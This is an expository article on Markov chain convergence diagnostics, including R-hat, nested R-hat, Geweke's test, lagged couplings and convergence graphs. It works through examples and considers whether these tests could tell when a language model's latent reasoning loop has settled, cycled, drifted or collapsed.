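# Markov chain convergence diagnostics as monitors of latent reasoning loops

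## Latent reasoning loops and what it means for one to settle

Markov chain convergence diagnostics are statistical tests of whether a random sampling procedure has run long enough for its output to be usable. Statisticians have relied on them for decades. A latent reasoning loop is a newer kind of computation in which an AI model updates a hidden vector, a long list of numbers, many times before it answers, without writing the steps as text. Both procedures repeat one update, and somebody has to decide when to stop them. This raises the question of whether the same tests, or close relatives of them, could be used to distinguish a reasoning loop that has finished from one that has not, or from one that has gone wrong.

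*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its hidden state through the same few layers repeatedly. Its designers chose an average of 32 passes for training, so the fact that the model has made 32 passes over a particular maths problem does not show that it has finished. The number of passes needed varies by task. Huginn's scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, levelled off after fewer passes than its scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. If the model had written out its working, a reader could check whether the last line reached a result, but the hidden state is a vector and can't be read that way.

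### Two kinds of loop

Huginn is a looped model, or recurrent-depth model: it applies one block of layers repeatedly to its hidden state for a single input. In symbols,

z(k+1) = f(z(k); x),

where x is the input, z(k) is the hidden state after k updates, and f is the block, whose weights stay the same at every pass. In Huginn two layers first turn the text into numbers, four layers form the loop, and two more turn the final state into probabilities for the next word, so 32 passes amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. The starting state z(0) is random noise. The input enters again at every pass, for a reason that Geiping and colleagues explain by comparison with gradient descent, the standard method of minimising a function by small downhill steps. A procedure that fits data needs the data at each step. If the data came in only through the starting state, the result would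 depend on where the loop began.

Standard looped language models run for a preset number of passes. The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) instead repeat the update until the residual, ‖f(z; x) − z‖, is small. The residual is the size of the change that one more update would make.

The other kind of loop feeds vectors back through the model's context. An ordinary language model turns its last hidden state into a word, appends the word to the text, and processes the longer text to get the next one. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut out the word. Their method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), places the last hidden state directly in the context as the next input, where the embedding of a word would otherwise go. They call such a vector a continuous thought. One special marker opens the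 latent stretch and another closes it. If the opening marker stands at position i, then the input at a later position t inside the stretch is

[e(x1), …, e(xi), h(i), h(i+1), …, h(t−1)],

with e(·) for the embedding of a word and h(·) for a hidden state. After the closing marker the model goes back to words.

Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages, starting with worked solutions in words. At stage k, continuous thoughts replaced the first k written steps, and the training objective scored only the remaining text. On GSM8K, using the small model GPT-2 as the base and six continuous thoughts per problem, Coconut got 34.1% of answers right. Training the same base model to answer directly gave 16.5%, and training it to write out its steps gave 42.9%. When Coconut was trained on the final format from the start, its accuracy fell to 14.4%.

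They considered ending the latent stretch either when a classifier that examines each vector signals to stop, or after a fixed number of vectors for every problem. Both worked about equally well, so they chose the fixed number because it was simpler. Their main runs therefore didn't check whether the reasoning was complete.

A looped model can settle because it overwrites a state of fixed size, and that state can stop changing. Coconut's context only grows, so the closest it can come to settling is for each new vector to be almost the same as the one before. This is probably undesirable, because the change from one vector to the next can be part of the model's search for an answer. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up concepts, Hao and colleagues interrupted the latent stretch and made the model continue in words, to see which concept it favoured. After one continuous thought,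 the leading candidate was "lempus", with probability 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", with probability 0.87, which the model had reached through a different branch of the puzzle.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) defines both kinds of loop and treats them as deterministic, so the same question from the same starting state always gives the same sequence of states. Randomness normally enters a language model's reasoning when the model samples the words it writes. Xu and Sato prove that this randomness lets written reasoning sample from some distributions that deterministic latent reasoning cannot reach. Statisticians designed their convergence tests for random processes, so applying them to deterministic loops takes some care.

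### Chains, fixed points and basins

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. For example, a town's weather is a Markov chain if a dry day is followed by a wet one with probability 0.1 and a wet day by a dry one with probability 0.3, regardless of earlier weather. In the long run, 75% of days are dry and 25% are wet. This split is the chain's stationary distribution, because if today is dry with probability 0.75, so is tomorrow (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75). Mixing is the chain's approach to this distribution as the starting point loses its influence. The chance of a dry day tomorrow is 0.9 if today is dry and 0.3 if today is wet, a gap of 0.6. Each further day multiplies the gap by 0.6, so for the tenth day ahead it is about 0.006.

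In Markov chain Monte Carlo, statisticians design a chain whose stationary distribution is the one they want to study, run it, and treat the states it visits as draws from that distribution. The review *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) states that, under standard conditions, the distribution of the state converges to the stationary one from any starting value. The method relies on this guarantee. The probability of each state converges, but the state itself keeps changing for as long as the chain runs, as the weather in the town does.

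A loop without randomness can settle on a single state. For example, one method for finding the square root of x repeatedly replaces a guess z with the average of z and x/z, so that f(z; x) = (z + x/z)/2. For x = 9 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 5, 3.4, 3.02 and 3.0001, and later ones stay very close to 3. The number 3 is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, since nearby guesses move toward it. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines an attractor more generally as a set of states surrounded by some region from which every trajectory's distance to the set shrinks to zero. The set can be a single point or a cycle of states that the loop visits in turn. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points from which the loop converges to it.

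With a first guess of −1, the same recipe goes to −3. Every positive guess belongs to the basin of 3 and every negative guess to the basin of −3. If the question asked for the side length of a square of area 9, then −3 is a spurious attractor, one that decodes to a wrong answer, and the residual there is exactly as small as at 3. A loop is path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour for a given input from any starting state. The recipe is not path independent, because the sign of the first guess determines the result. Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn its random start and its repeated input partly to promote path independence.

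Some latent loops contain randomness and are Markov chains in the ordinary sense. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) refines each continuous thought with Langevin steps, which move the vector toward lower values of a learned energy function and add Gaussian noise. The next vector depends only on the current one and a fixed context, and under the usual assumptions, including small steps, the chain has a known stationary distribution. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) adds a little noise to every update of its puzzle-solving loops. Geiping and colleagues also tried noise but left it out after seeing no benefit in preliminary tests, so only Huginn's starting state is random.

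For noisy loops, *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) distinguishes convergence along one trajectory from convergence to a common distribution across starting points. The distinction also applies to the square-root recipe, where each run converges but runs from different starting points can reach different values, so a single run isn't enough to detect the difference.

### What a monitor would have to tell apart

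Whether the state has stopped changing is a separate question from whether the answer is right. Six labels cover the cases that matter here, and the last column gives each one a counterpart in the square-root recipe or a broken version of it.

| Outcome | What the loop is doing | Counterpart for x = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled and right | Further updates barely change the state, and it decodes to the right answer | The guess has reached 3 |
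| Settled and wrong | Further updates barely change the state, and it decodes to a wrong answer | The guess has reached −3 |
| Collapsed | The state no longer depends on the input, or the answer no longer depends on the loop | The update z/2 + 1 ends at 2 for every x |
| Cycling | The state keeps returning to the same places in turn | The update 9/z, without the averaging, gives 1, 9, 1, 9 |
| Drifting | The state moves on without returning or approaching a limit, and the answer gets no better | The update z + 0.01 |
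| Still moving usefully | The state is changing, and the change serves the answer | The guess is 5, on its way to 3 |

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics* treats reasoning as complete when the state reaches a stable fixed point. That fits the first row of the table but not the second. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows near-stationary states with right answers, near-stationary states with wrong ones, and right answers from trajectories that kept moving. These are hand-picked examples, so they show that each combination occurs but not how often. Huang, Geng and Kolter found that picking the run with the smallest residual can do worse than a majority vote among runs when training has not aligned the attractors with correct solutions. They describe convergence as a learned proxy for correctness whose reliability varies from model to model.

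A latent reasoning loop can appear active even when it has collapsed. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) examines a model that switches between words and latent steps. On problems the model had solved with latent reasoning, setting the latent vector to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, but replacing it with a random vector of the same length cut accuracy by only 9.5 points. At every latent step, the model also assigned a probability of nearly 1 to leaving latent mode, whether its answer was right or wrong. Only a required minimum number of steps kept the latent stretch from ending after one step.

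The threshold for calling a state settled is a convention. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, call a token (a word or piece of a word) converged once its state changes by less than 2% per loop and stays below that for as long as they observe it. They measure each token separately because tokens in the same text settle at different depths, and later ones sometimes settle before earlier ones. The rule can miss slow drift, since a vector that grew by 1.9% at every loop would count as converged but double in length within 37 loops. Researchers also disagree about whether looped language models should have fixed points. Huang, Shi and colleagues report that some train models to have them, while others keep the loop count small and do without them.

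Cycling needs a different measurement, since a cycling state changes substantially at every step. *Input-Conditioned Search* detects a cycle of length p by comparing each state with the one p steps earlier and looking for 16 consecutive differences below a tolerance. The behaviour observed also depends on which layer is measured. Geiping and colleagues saw some of Huginn's states orbit and others move steadily in one direction. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined individual layers inside the loop and found that when a token's state orbits or drifts this way at one layer, it often shows fixed-point behaviour at another.

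The last label may be the hardest to assign. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, a puzzle solver that stops when its state stops changing. As the model approaches a solution, its state flips from side to side. When they removed the flipping component at that stage, the rest of the state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same, so the flipping had only caused delay. When they suppressed the flipping before the output had stabilised, performance fell. An observer who saw only the oscillation could not have told whether it was still needed.

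Park and Rusch then built a model in which part of the state can rotate without affecting the answer. The raw vector keeps rotating while everything relevant to the answer converges. A monitor that measured the raw vector would label this loop as cycling even though, for practical purposes, it has settled.

### Why borrow tests from samplers

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, observe that latent reasoning models are harder for people to monitor because they do not reason in natural language. Markov chain convergence diagnostics need neither readable text nor a correct answer. The best known, the Gelman–Rubin statistic or R-hat, compares the variation between several chains with the variation within them, and statisticians take values near 1 as a sign that the chains agree. The calculation does not use the distribution that the chains are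 supposed to sample, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out. Someone monitoring a latent loop is in a similar position, with numbers to compare but, outside benchmarks, no correct answers to check them against.

Looped models with a random start suit this kind of comparison because they can run the same question from several starts without modification. Coconut is less convenient because the question determines its first continuous thought, so repeated runs would produce identical vectors unless someone perturbed them.

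*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that convergence diagnostics can indicate that a chain has not converged but cannot guarantee that it has. Its example is a chain that has explored only one peak of a two-peaked distribution. Similarly, ten runs of the square-root recipe from ten negative guesses would agree almost perfectly on −3 and miss the other root, 3.

No published study appears to have computed R-hat, or a similar sampler statistic, on the latent reasoning states of a language model. The nearest precedent comes from simulated robot control. In *Policy Gradient With Serial Markov Chain Reasoning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2022) built an agent that chooses each movement by running a Markov chain over candidate actions. Each step draws a new candidate at random, given the current candidate and the situation. The agent runs several chains in parallel from actions it considered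 recently, updates a multivariate version of R-hat after each step, and picks one of the visited candidates once the value is 1.1 or lower. Harder tasks generally took more steps. On two representative tasks, this stopping rule did as well as always running three times the average number of steps, and visibly better than always running the average number.

So R-hat can work as a stopping rule for a learned iterative computation under favourable conditions. The agent's chain is random by design, and its state is a short list of motor commands. Cetin and Celiktutan also prove that the chain converges to the same steady state from any starting point if the probability density of moving from any action to any other stays above some positive minimum. Huginn's loop, by contrast, is deterministic after its first state, works on 5,280 numbers for every token, and has no such proof.

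## Statistical methods: how convergence diagnostics for samplers work

Cetin and Celiktutan's robot controller used a multivariate version of R-hat. The standard version is computed for one quantity at a time, such as one coordinate of the state. To compute it, the user runs several chains from different starting points, discards the early part of each as warm-up, and keeps N values of the quantity, called draws, from each chain.

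Two variances go into the formula. W is the variance of the draws within a chain, averaged over the chains. B/N is the variance of the chains' means. (The usual definition of B contains a factor of N, and the formula divides it out again.) Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give R-hat as

R-hat = √( [ (N−1)/N · W + B/N ] / W ),

and the manual of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, has the same formula.

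The numerator estimates the variance of the stationary distribution. Suppose the chains have already reached that distribution, and call its variance σ². Each chain's mean differs a little from the true mean, and it varies from chain to chain with some variance v. The mean squared distance of draws from their own chain's mean is (N−1)/N · W. This averages σ² − v, because draws lie closer on average to their own chain's mean than to the true mean. B/N averages v, so the two terms add up to σ² on average, however strongly successive draws are correlated.

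Before convergence, the means of chains that started far apart are still far apart, which makes the sum in the numerator too large. Each chain has also covered only part of the distribution, which makes W too small. The ratio is therefore above 1, and it falls towards 1 as the chains lengthen. The square root turns this ratio of variances into a ratio of standard deviations. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* omits the square root, so a value of 1.1 there corresponds to about 1.05 on the usual scale.

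For example, the two chains (1, 2, 3, 2) and (4, 5, 6, 5), of four draws each, both have variance 2/3, so W = 2/3. Their means are 2 and 5, and the variance of those two means is 4.5. The numerator is 3/4 × 2/3 + 4.5 = 5, and R-hat is √(5 ÷ 2/3) = √7.5, or about 2.74. The problem is visible only when the chains are compared, because neither looks odd on its own.

The chains (1, 2, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 2, 1) both have a mean of 2, so B/N is zero and R-hat is √(0.5 ÷ 2/3), or about 0.87. This is the lowest value the formula allows for four draws, √((N−1)/N), and any two chains with equal means would get it, converged or not. With 1,000 draws per chain, the minimum is 0.9995. Four draws can therefore expose a gross disagreement, but a low value from four draws is weak evidence of convergence. *Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), a study of short chains, removes this minimum by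 replacing (N−1)/N with 1. R-hat becomes √(1 + (B/N)/W), which cannot fall below 1, though four draws still carry no more information than before.

### Why the chains must start far apart

R-hat measures disagreement between chains, so chains that start close together may agree from the first step without having converged. To avoid this, Gelman, Rubin and colleagues (1992), in *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches*, a printed discussion of a rival test, recommend drawing the starting points from a distribution that is roughly centred on the target but wider than it. They also explain that one long chain is not enough, because it can depend on its past over stretches too long to detect from that chain alone, and because between-chain variance can't be estimated from a single chain.

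How wide is wide enough? Margossian and colleagues worked this out for a simple case, in which the target is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the state drifts towards the target's mean while receiving steady noise. The starting points have standard deviation σ₀, and their centre lies some distance from the target's mean. That distance is the initial bias. After running time T, two things hold:

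- the remaining bias is the initial bias times e^(−T);
- the starting points contribute σ₀² / (σ²(e^(2T) − 1)) to the ratio of between-chain to within-chain variance.

After a short time, the squared bias and this ratio shrink at the same rate. Measuring the bias requires already knowing the answer, but the disagreement between chains can be measured without it, so Margossian and colleagues treat that disagreement as a "proxy clock" for the bias.

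R-hat tracks the decay of bias only if the starting points are spread widely enough. Suppose σ is 1 and the starting points centre on a value 10 away from the target's mean. If their standard deviation is 0.1, their contribution puts R-hat at about 1.0008 at T = 1, while the average state is still 3.7σ from the target's mean. If their standard deviation is 10, R-hat is about 4.1 at T = 1 and doesn't drop to 1.01 until T is about 4.3, when the bias is down to 0.14. If the spread is too wide, the chains keep disagreeing long after the bias has gone.

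Nothing guarantees that the noise from which Huginn starts is wide in this sense.

### What splitting, ranking and folding repair

The basic R-hat looks only at chain means and chain variances, and this leaves gaps. Vehtari and colleagues combine three repairs.

Splitting each chain in half helps R-hat detect drift. If two chains both have the values (1, 2, 3, 4), they are still climbing, but their means are equal and R-hat is 0.87. Splitting them gives four chains, (1, 2), (3, 4), (1, 2) and (3, 4), with means of 1.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 3.5. R-hat rises to about 1.78 because the early and late halves have different means. Split R-hat is now the standard form, and the *Posterior Analysis* chapter of Stan's manual describes splitting as the first step of its calculation.

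Rank-normalising limits the effect of extreme values on R-hat. A few enormous draws can inflate W so much that R-hat stays close to 1 even when the chains differ, and for some distributions the variance is infinite, so R-hat is not properly defined. Rank-normalising pools the draws from all chains, replaces each draw with its rank, and converts the rank into the value that a normally distributed draw of that rank would typically have. R-hat is then computed from these values. An outlier keeps its rank, but its distance from the other draws no longer affects R-hat. The result is also the same whether the user monitors a positive quantity or its logarithm.

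Folding helps R-hat detect chains that share a centre but differ in spread. For example, the chains (−1, 1, −2, 2) and (−5, 5, −6, 6) both have mean 0, so the ordinary R-hat is again 0.87, although the second chain ranges about three times as widely. Folding replaces each draw with its distance from the median of all the draws, which here is 0. The chains become (1, 1, 2, 2) and (5, 5, 6, 6), and R-hat is nearly 5. Vehtari and colleagues compute the split, rank-normalised R-hat on both the original and the folded draws and report the larger of the two.

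Gelman and Rubin's original threshold was 1.1. They read R-hat as the factor by which the chains' spread might still shrink if the run continued, so 1.1 meant that running longer would shrink it only slightly. Vehtari and colleagues point out that this reading can fail because the early steps may pull all the chains to the middle of the distribution, and R-hat can dip below 1.1 before they spread out again. They recommend a threshold of 1.01 and at least four chains. To compare the two thresholds, they added a fault by hand to four chains of independent normal draws and looked for the smallest fault that each threshold would detect.

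| Fault | Smallest fault caught at 1.01 | Smallest fault caught at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains share a trend | Trend makes up 2% of total variance | Trend makes up 30% |
| One chain has a shifted mean | Shift of a third of a standard deviation | Shift of a whole standard deviation |
| One chain is too narrow (folded R-hat) | Under three quarters of the others' standard deviation | Under one quarter |

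There is no single agreed threshold for R-hat. The documentation page *Rhat*, for Stan's R interface, recommends 1.05, while Stan's manual gives 1.01 as a general value and allows others depending on the use. Cetin and Celiktutan's controller stopped at 1.1, which is lenient compared with the other thresholds in this table.

The Stan manual warns against monitoring only some quantities, because a converged chain has converged for every function of its state, and a single function that has not converged casts doubt on the rest. For Huginn, a complete check would require 5,280 R-hat values per token. The manual also cautions that R-hat relies on strong assumptions, roughly that the monitored quantity is normally distributed.

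### Effective sample size

Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other, so a thousand of them hold less information than a thousand independent ones. Effective sample size puts a number on the loss. If ρ₁ is the correlation between draws one step apart, ρ₂ between draws two steps apart, and so on, then

effective sample size = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

If ρ₁ is 0.9 and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step, to 0.81, 0.729 and so on, the correlations sum to 9 and the denominator is 19. In that chain, 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and an average computed from them has a standard error more than four times as large as it would be with 1,000 independent draws. Correlations can also be negative. If ρ₁ is −0.5 and each further step multiplies the correlation by −0.5, the denominator is one third and 1,000 draws are equivalent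 to 3,000 independent ones, at least for estimating the mean.

In practice the correlations have to come from the draws themselves, and the estimates for distant steps are mostly noise, so software cuts the sum off at some point. Vehtari and colleagues also bring in the comparison between chains. Their estimate of the correlation at lag t is

1 − (W − average of s²ρ over the chains) / V,

where s² is the variance of a single chain, ρ is that chain's own correlation at lag t, and V is the numerator from R-hat. When the chains disagree, V is large, every estimated correlation moves towards 1, and the effective sample size collapses. If the chains are stuck in separate regions, it comes out close to the number of regions, however many draws there are. A calculation from one chain would miss this completely.

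Effective sample size depends on what the user wants to estimate. Vehtari and colleagues therefore report one figure for the bulk of the distribution, computed from the ranks, and another for its tails, which is the smaller of the effective sample sizes for the 5% and 95% quantiles. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* defines a version for whole vectors as N(|Λ|/|Σ|)^(1/p), where N is the number of draws, p is the number of coordinates, Λ is the covariance matrix of the state, Σ is the covariance matrix for the error of the average, and the bars denote determinants. The determinant of an estimated covariance matrix is zero unless there are more draws than coordinates, so a vector of 5,280 numbers would need at least 5,281 draws for the formula to be usable.

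R-hat checks whether chains have converged, while effective sample size measures the precision of estimates from chains that are already stationary. Margossian and colleagues advise establishing convergence first, because effective sample size can mislead when chains aren't stationary. But R-hat also needs enough draws to be reliable, so Vehtari and colleagues use it only if each half-chain has an effective sample size of at least 50, or 400 in total for four chains split in half.

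This is a serious obstacle for reasoning loops. Four runs of Huginn at its average training depth of 32 passes yield 128 states per token, including any later discarded as warm-up, and neighbouring states are unlikely to be independent.

### Many short chains

Statisticians have met a version of this problem. Modern graphics processors can run thousands of chains almost as quickly as one, and with thousands of chains a single draw from each may be enough for a precise average. R-hat does not recognise this. Margossian and colleagues prove that for stationary chains whose draws are not negatively correlated, the quantity their form of R-hat measures is at least

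√(1 + 1/E),

where E is the effective sample size of one chain. To get down to 1.01, each chain needs about 50 effective draws, and adding more chains doesn't help. In a demonstration on a standard two-dimensional test distribution, 512 warmed-up chains reached the desired precision after one draw each. R-hat could still be above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain.

The variance of a chain's mean has two parts. The part that matters for convergence, which Margossian and colleagues call the nonstationary variance, comes from the starting point and disappears once the draws no longer depend on where the chain began. The other, the persistent variance, comes from the chain's own randomness and shrinks only as the chain collects more draws. R-hat adds the two together, so it can't easily distinguish a short chain that has converged from one that hasn't.

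Nested R-hat separates them by changing how the chains start. Instead of giving every chain its own starting point, the user picks K points and starts M chains from each, with different random numbers. The M chains from one point form a superchain. Averaging over a superchain divides the persistent variance by M and leaves the nonstationary variance untouched, because all M chains share their starting point. The statistic is

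nested R-hat = √(1 + variance of the superchain means / average variance within a superchain),

and with M = 1 it reduces to their form of ordinary R-hat.

Nested R-hat works even with one draw per chain. Suppose that two chains from one starting point end at 1 and 3, and two from another end at 6 and 8. The variance within each pair is 2, and the variance of the pairs' means, 2 and 7, is 12.5. Nested R-hat is therefore √(1 + 12.5/2), or about 2.69. With one draw per chain and M chains per starting point, the persistent variance contributes exactly 1/M under the root, so converged chains in pairs would give about √1.5, or 1.22. Because this contribution is known exactly, a user who will tolerate a scaled nonstationary variance of τ can set the cutoff at √(1 + 1/M + τ), which is about 1.004 for M = 128 and τ = 0.0001.

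Margossian and colleagues tested nested R-hat on six target distributions with 2,048 chains, grouped into 16 superchains of 128. Large values of the statistic coincided with large errors. Below the threshold, errors were close to those expected from stationary chains, though in some cases large errors were slightly too common. On a target with two well-separated peaks, the chains never converged and the statistic stayed high throughout. The number of superchains, K, also affects reliability. With two superchains, all the chains may agree by chance early on, and with 1,024 the statistic is noisy near convergence. For 2,048 chains, they suggest between 8 and 256 superchains, each with its own starting point.

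Nested R-hat needs only one state from each run, so it is the variant best suited to short loops. But it requires random updates, which a deterministic loop lacks.

### Early against late

The rival test that Gelman and Rubin were discussing in 1992 needs only one chain. Geweke (1991), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Posterior Moments*, used methods from the analysis of time series to judge a sampler's accuracy. The test that carries Geweke's name compares the mean of an early part of the chain with the mean of a late part. The usual choice is the first 10% and the last 50%, according to STA 360/602L's *Gibbs sampling IV*, a set of university lecture slides. The statistic is

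z = (early mean − late mean) / √(SE²(early) + SE²(late)),

where SE is the standard error of each mean. If the chain was stationary throughout and is long enough, z follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 is a warning.

Correlation between draws increases the standard errors, which can change the result of the test. Suppose a chain of 1,000 draws has standard deviation 1, and the mean is 4.6 over the first 100 draws and 5.0 over the last 500. If the draws were independent, the squared standard errors would be 1/100 and 1/500, and z would be about −3.7, which is strong evidence of drift. If the draws are as correlated as in the earlier example, where 19 draws carry as much information as one independent draw, both squared errors are 19 times as large and z is only about −0.8, so the same gap could easily be due to chance. Geweke's time-series methods include this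 correlation when estimating the standard errors.

The printed discussion included other criticisms of the test besides Gelman and colleagues' case for several chains. Polson and Roberts objected that it covers only the quantity under observation, and that a chain that starts near the true answer could pass long before it had converged. Naylor disliked having to work through a separate statistic for each quantity of interest. Geweke agreed and suggested studying a single combined statistic. Naylor's objection is more serious with thousands of coordinates, because in a perfectly stationary chain of 5,280 coordinates, about 264 would fail the test at the 5% level by chance.

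Still, this is the cheapest test of the lot, and the only one here that was designed for a single run.

### Chains that meet

Coupling methods measure how far a chain is from its stationary distribution, whereas R-hat and Geweke's test only warn that the chain may not have converged. A coupling runs two chains with shared random numbers so that each still follows its own transition rule exactly, but the two are as likely as possible to land on the same state, after which they move together.

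The two-state weather chain shows why this is informative. One copy of the town starts on a dry day and another on a wet day. The next day is dry with probability 0.9 for the first copy and 0.3 for the second, so they can share a dry day with probability 0.3. In the same way, they can share a wet day with probability 0.1. They therefore meet with probability 0.4 each day and stay apart with probability 0.6. The probability that they are still apart after ten days is 0.6¹⁰, which equals the gap of about 0.006 already found for the tenth day ahead.

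Here the transition probabilities were known. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, need only the ability to simulate. They give the first chain a head start of L steps and then run the pair jointly until the first chain's state at some step τ equals the second chain's state at step τ − L. The distance in question is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. For the distribution of the state after t steps, they prove that

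distance from stationarity ≤ average of max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The argument goes through a ladder of comparisons. The distribution at step t can be far from the stationary one only if it differs from the distribution at t + L, or that one from the distribution at t + 2L, and so on. Each of these differences is at most the chance that the lagged pair has not yet met by then, and the formula adds those chances up.

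With a lag of 100 and t = 50, for example, a pair that meets at step 120 contributes 0 to the average, and one that meets at step 400 contributes 3. The user averages these contributions over many runs. The true distance never exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 is useless, and short lags often produce such bounds. Biswas and colleagues suggest starting with a lag of 1 and raising it until the bound at t = 0 is close to 1. In their first example, the target was a standard normal distribution and every chain started at 10. A lag of 150 gave bounds close to the exact distances, while a lag of 1 gave looser bounds.

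The method requires a joint update that allows two chains to land on exactly the same state. Statisticians have built such updates for many common samplers, but Margossian and colleagues note that for some difficult high-dimensional problems, no known update makes the chains meet quickly. The theorem also assumes that the chain converges and that very late meetings are exponentially rare. The average over a finite number of repeats can be too low if none of them includes a very late meeting.

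### Grouping the chains that agree

According to SAS's software manual *Assessing Markov Chain Convergence*, a high R-hat can mean that the chains have settled around different peaks of the distribution or that they simply need to run longer. For a reasoning loop, the first cause would suggest several attractors, while the second would suggest that the loop was stopped too early.

Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, compute R-hat for every pair of chains. They draw each chain as a dot and join two dots when the pair's R-hat is below a threshold. If the dots form a single connected group, the chains agree. Two or more separate clusters suggest that each group of chains has settled in a different region. A dot with no connections represents either the only chain to reach some region or a chain that has failed to mix. A pairwise R-hat uses only two chains and is noisier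 than the usual one, so their default threshold is 1.05, and they advise repeating the analysis at several thresholds to see whether the clusters persist.

Eight chains sampling a target with two peaks side by side gave an overall R-hat of about 5.7 for the horizontal coordinate. The graph split them into groups of five and three, and no pair within a group had an R-hat above about 1.004. On the vertical coordinate, where the peaks coincide, all eight chains formed one group. Because the groups can differ between coordinates, the user can draw two graphs, one that joins chains only if they agree on every coordinate and one that joins them if they agree on at least one.

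A drug model describes how an anaesthetic moves between a central compartment of the body and two outer ones. Swapping the outer two leaves every predicted concentration unchanged. R-hat for the four exchange rates ranged from 8 to 18, which would normally indicate a severe failure to converge. The graph showed two groups with the values of the outer compartments interchanged, and quantities unaffected by the swap had R-hat close to 1. A latent loop could have the same kind of ambiguity if two different hidden vectors decode to one answer. R-hat would then be high for the vectors and low for the answers.

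Getting at least two chains into every region requires at least twice as many chains as regions, and usually more. If each of n chains lands in one of r regions at random, the expected number of isolated chains, meaning those alone in their region, is n(1 − 1/r)^(n−1). With four regions, eight chains meet the minimum but leave about one isolated on average, while 20 chains leave fewer than 0.1. However, if every chain has some small chance of failing independently, adding chains also produces more strays. High dimension makes isolated chains more likely because each added coordinate is another way for two chains to differ.

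Gu and colleagues stress that the size of a group reflects where the chains started and how the sampler moves, so it should not be taken as the probability of that region. A region that no chain visits does not appear in the graph.

The table gives the requirements of each test as its designers intended it for random samplers.

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
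| R-hat (split, rank-normalised, folded) | At least four chains, with about 50 effective draws per half-chain | Chains that differ in centre or spread, or drift over time | Starting points spread widely relative to their bias |
| Nested R-hat | Several starting points and many chains from each; one draw per chain is enough | Starting points that still influence the result | Widely spread starts, and updates random enough to separate chains with the same start |
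| Effective sample size | Enough draws to estimate correlations, preferably from several chains | Too little independent information for a stable estimate | Chains that are already close to stationary |
| Geweke's test | One long chain | A difference between early and late means | Standard errors that allow for correlation, and a late part that represents the target |
| Lagged coupling | Many repeated pairs of chains and a joint update that lets them meet | An upper bound on the distance from stationarity at each step | A chain that does converge, and very late meetings that are exponentially rare |
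| Convergence graph | At least twice as many chains as regions | Groups of chains in separate regions, and isolated chains | Chains long enough to settle within one region each, and starts that reach every region |

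## Proofs and simulations: when the diagnostics fail on samplers

Comparing chains can reveal a region only if at least one chain has visited it. Suppose a target distribution has two well-separated regions, no chain crosses between them during a run, and a random start falls in the basin of the larger one with probability 0.9. Four chains then all start in the larger basin with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In that case, R-hat is near 1 and the output contains no sign of the other region.

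Adding chains helps, but slowly if the missed basin is small. The table gives the probability that every chain misses it.

| Number of chains | Smaller basin catches 10% of starts | Smaller basin catches 1% of starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 16 | 19% | 85% |
| 32 | 3% | 72% |

Getting this probability below 5% takes 29 chains in the 10% case and 299 in the 1% case. Having one chain reach the smaller basin may not be enough, because it would appear as an isolated dot on the convergence graph. With four chains and a 10% basin, exactly one chain lands there 29% of the time. According to Gu and colleagues, if all chains agree on the graph, they may have explored several regions fully or may all have stayed in one.

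Geyer's *Introduction to MCMC* calls this kind of false convergence pseudo-convergence. The chain appears to have reached its stationary distribution but has explored only the part around its starting point, because moving to another part takes much longer than the run. Comparing chains from several starting points detects this if every such part contains a starting point. Someone who knows the target only through the sampler's output can't ensure that, and Geyer considers the comparison "worse than useless" then because it creates false confidence. Geyer would rather spend the computing time on one very long run, and mentions samplers that seemed to be converging until, after weeks, they reached a new region and the results changed radically. A longer run helps only if the chain can eventually move between parts, and the square-root recipe's chain never does.

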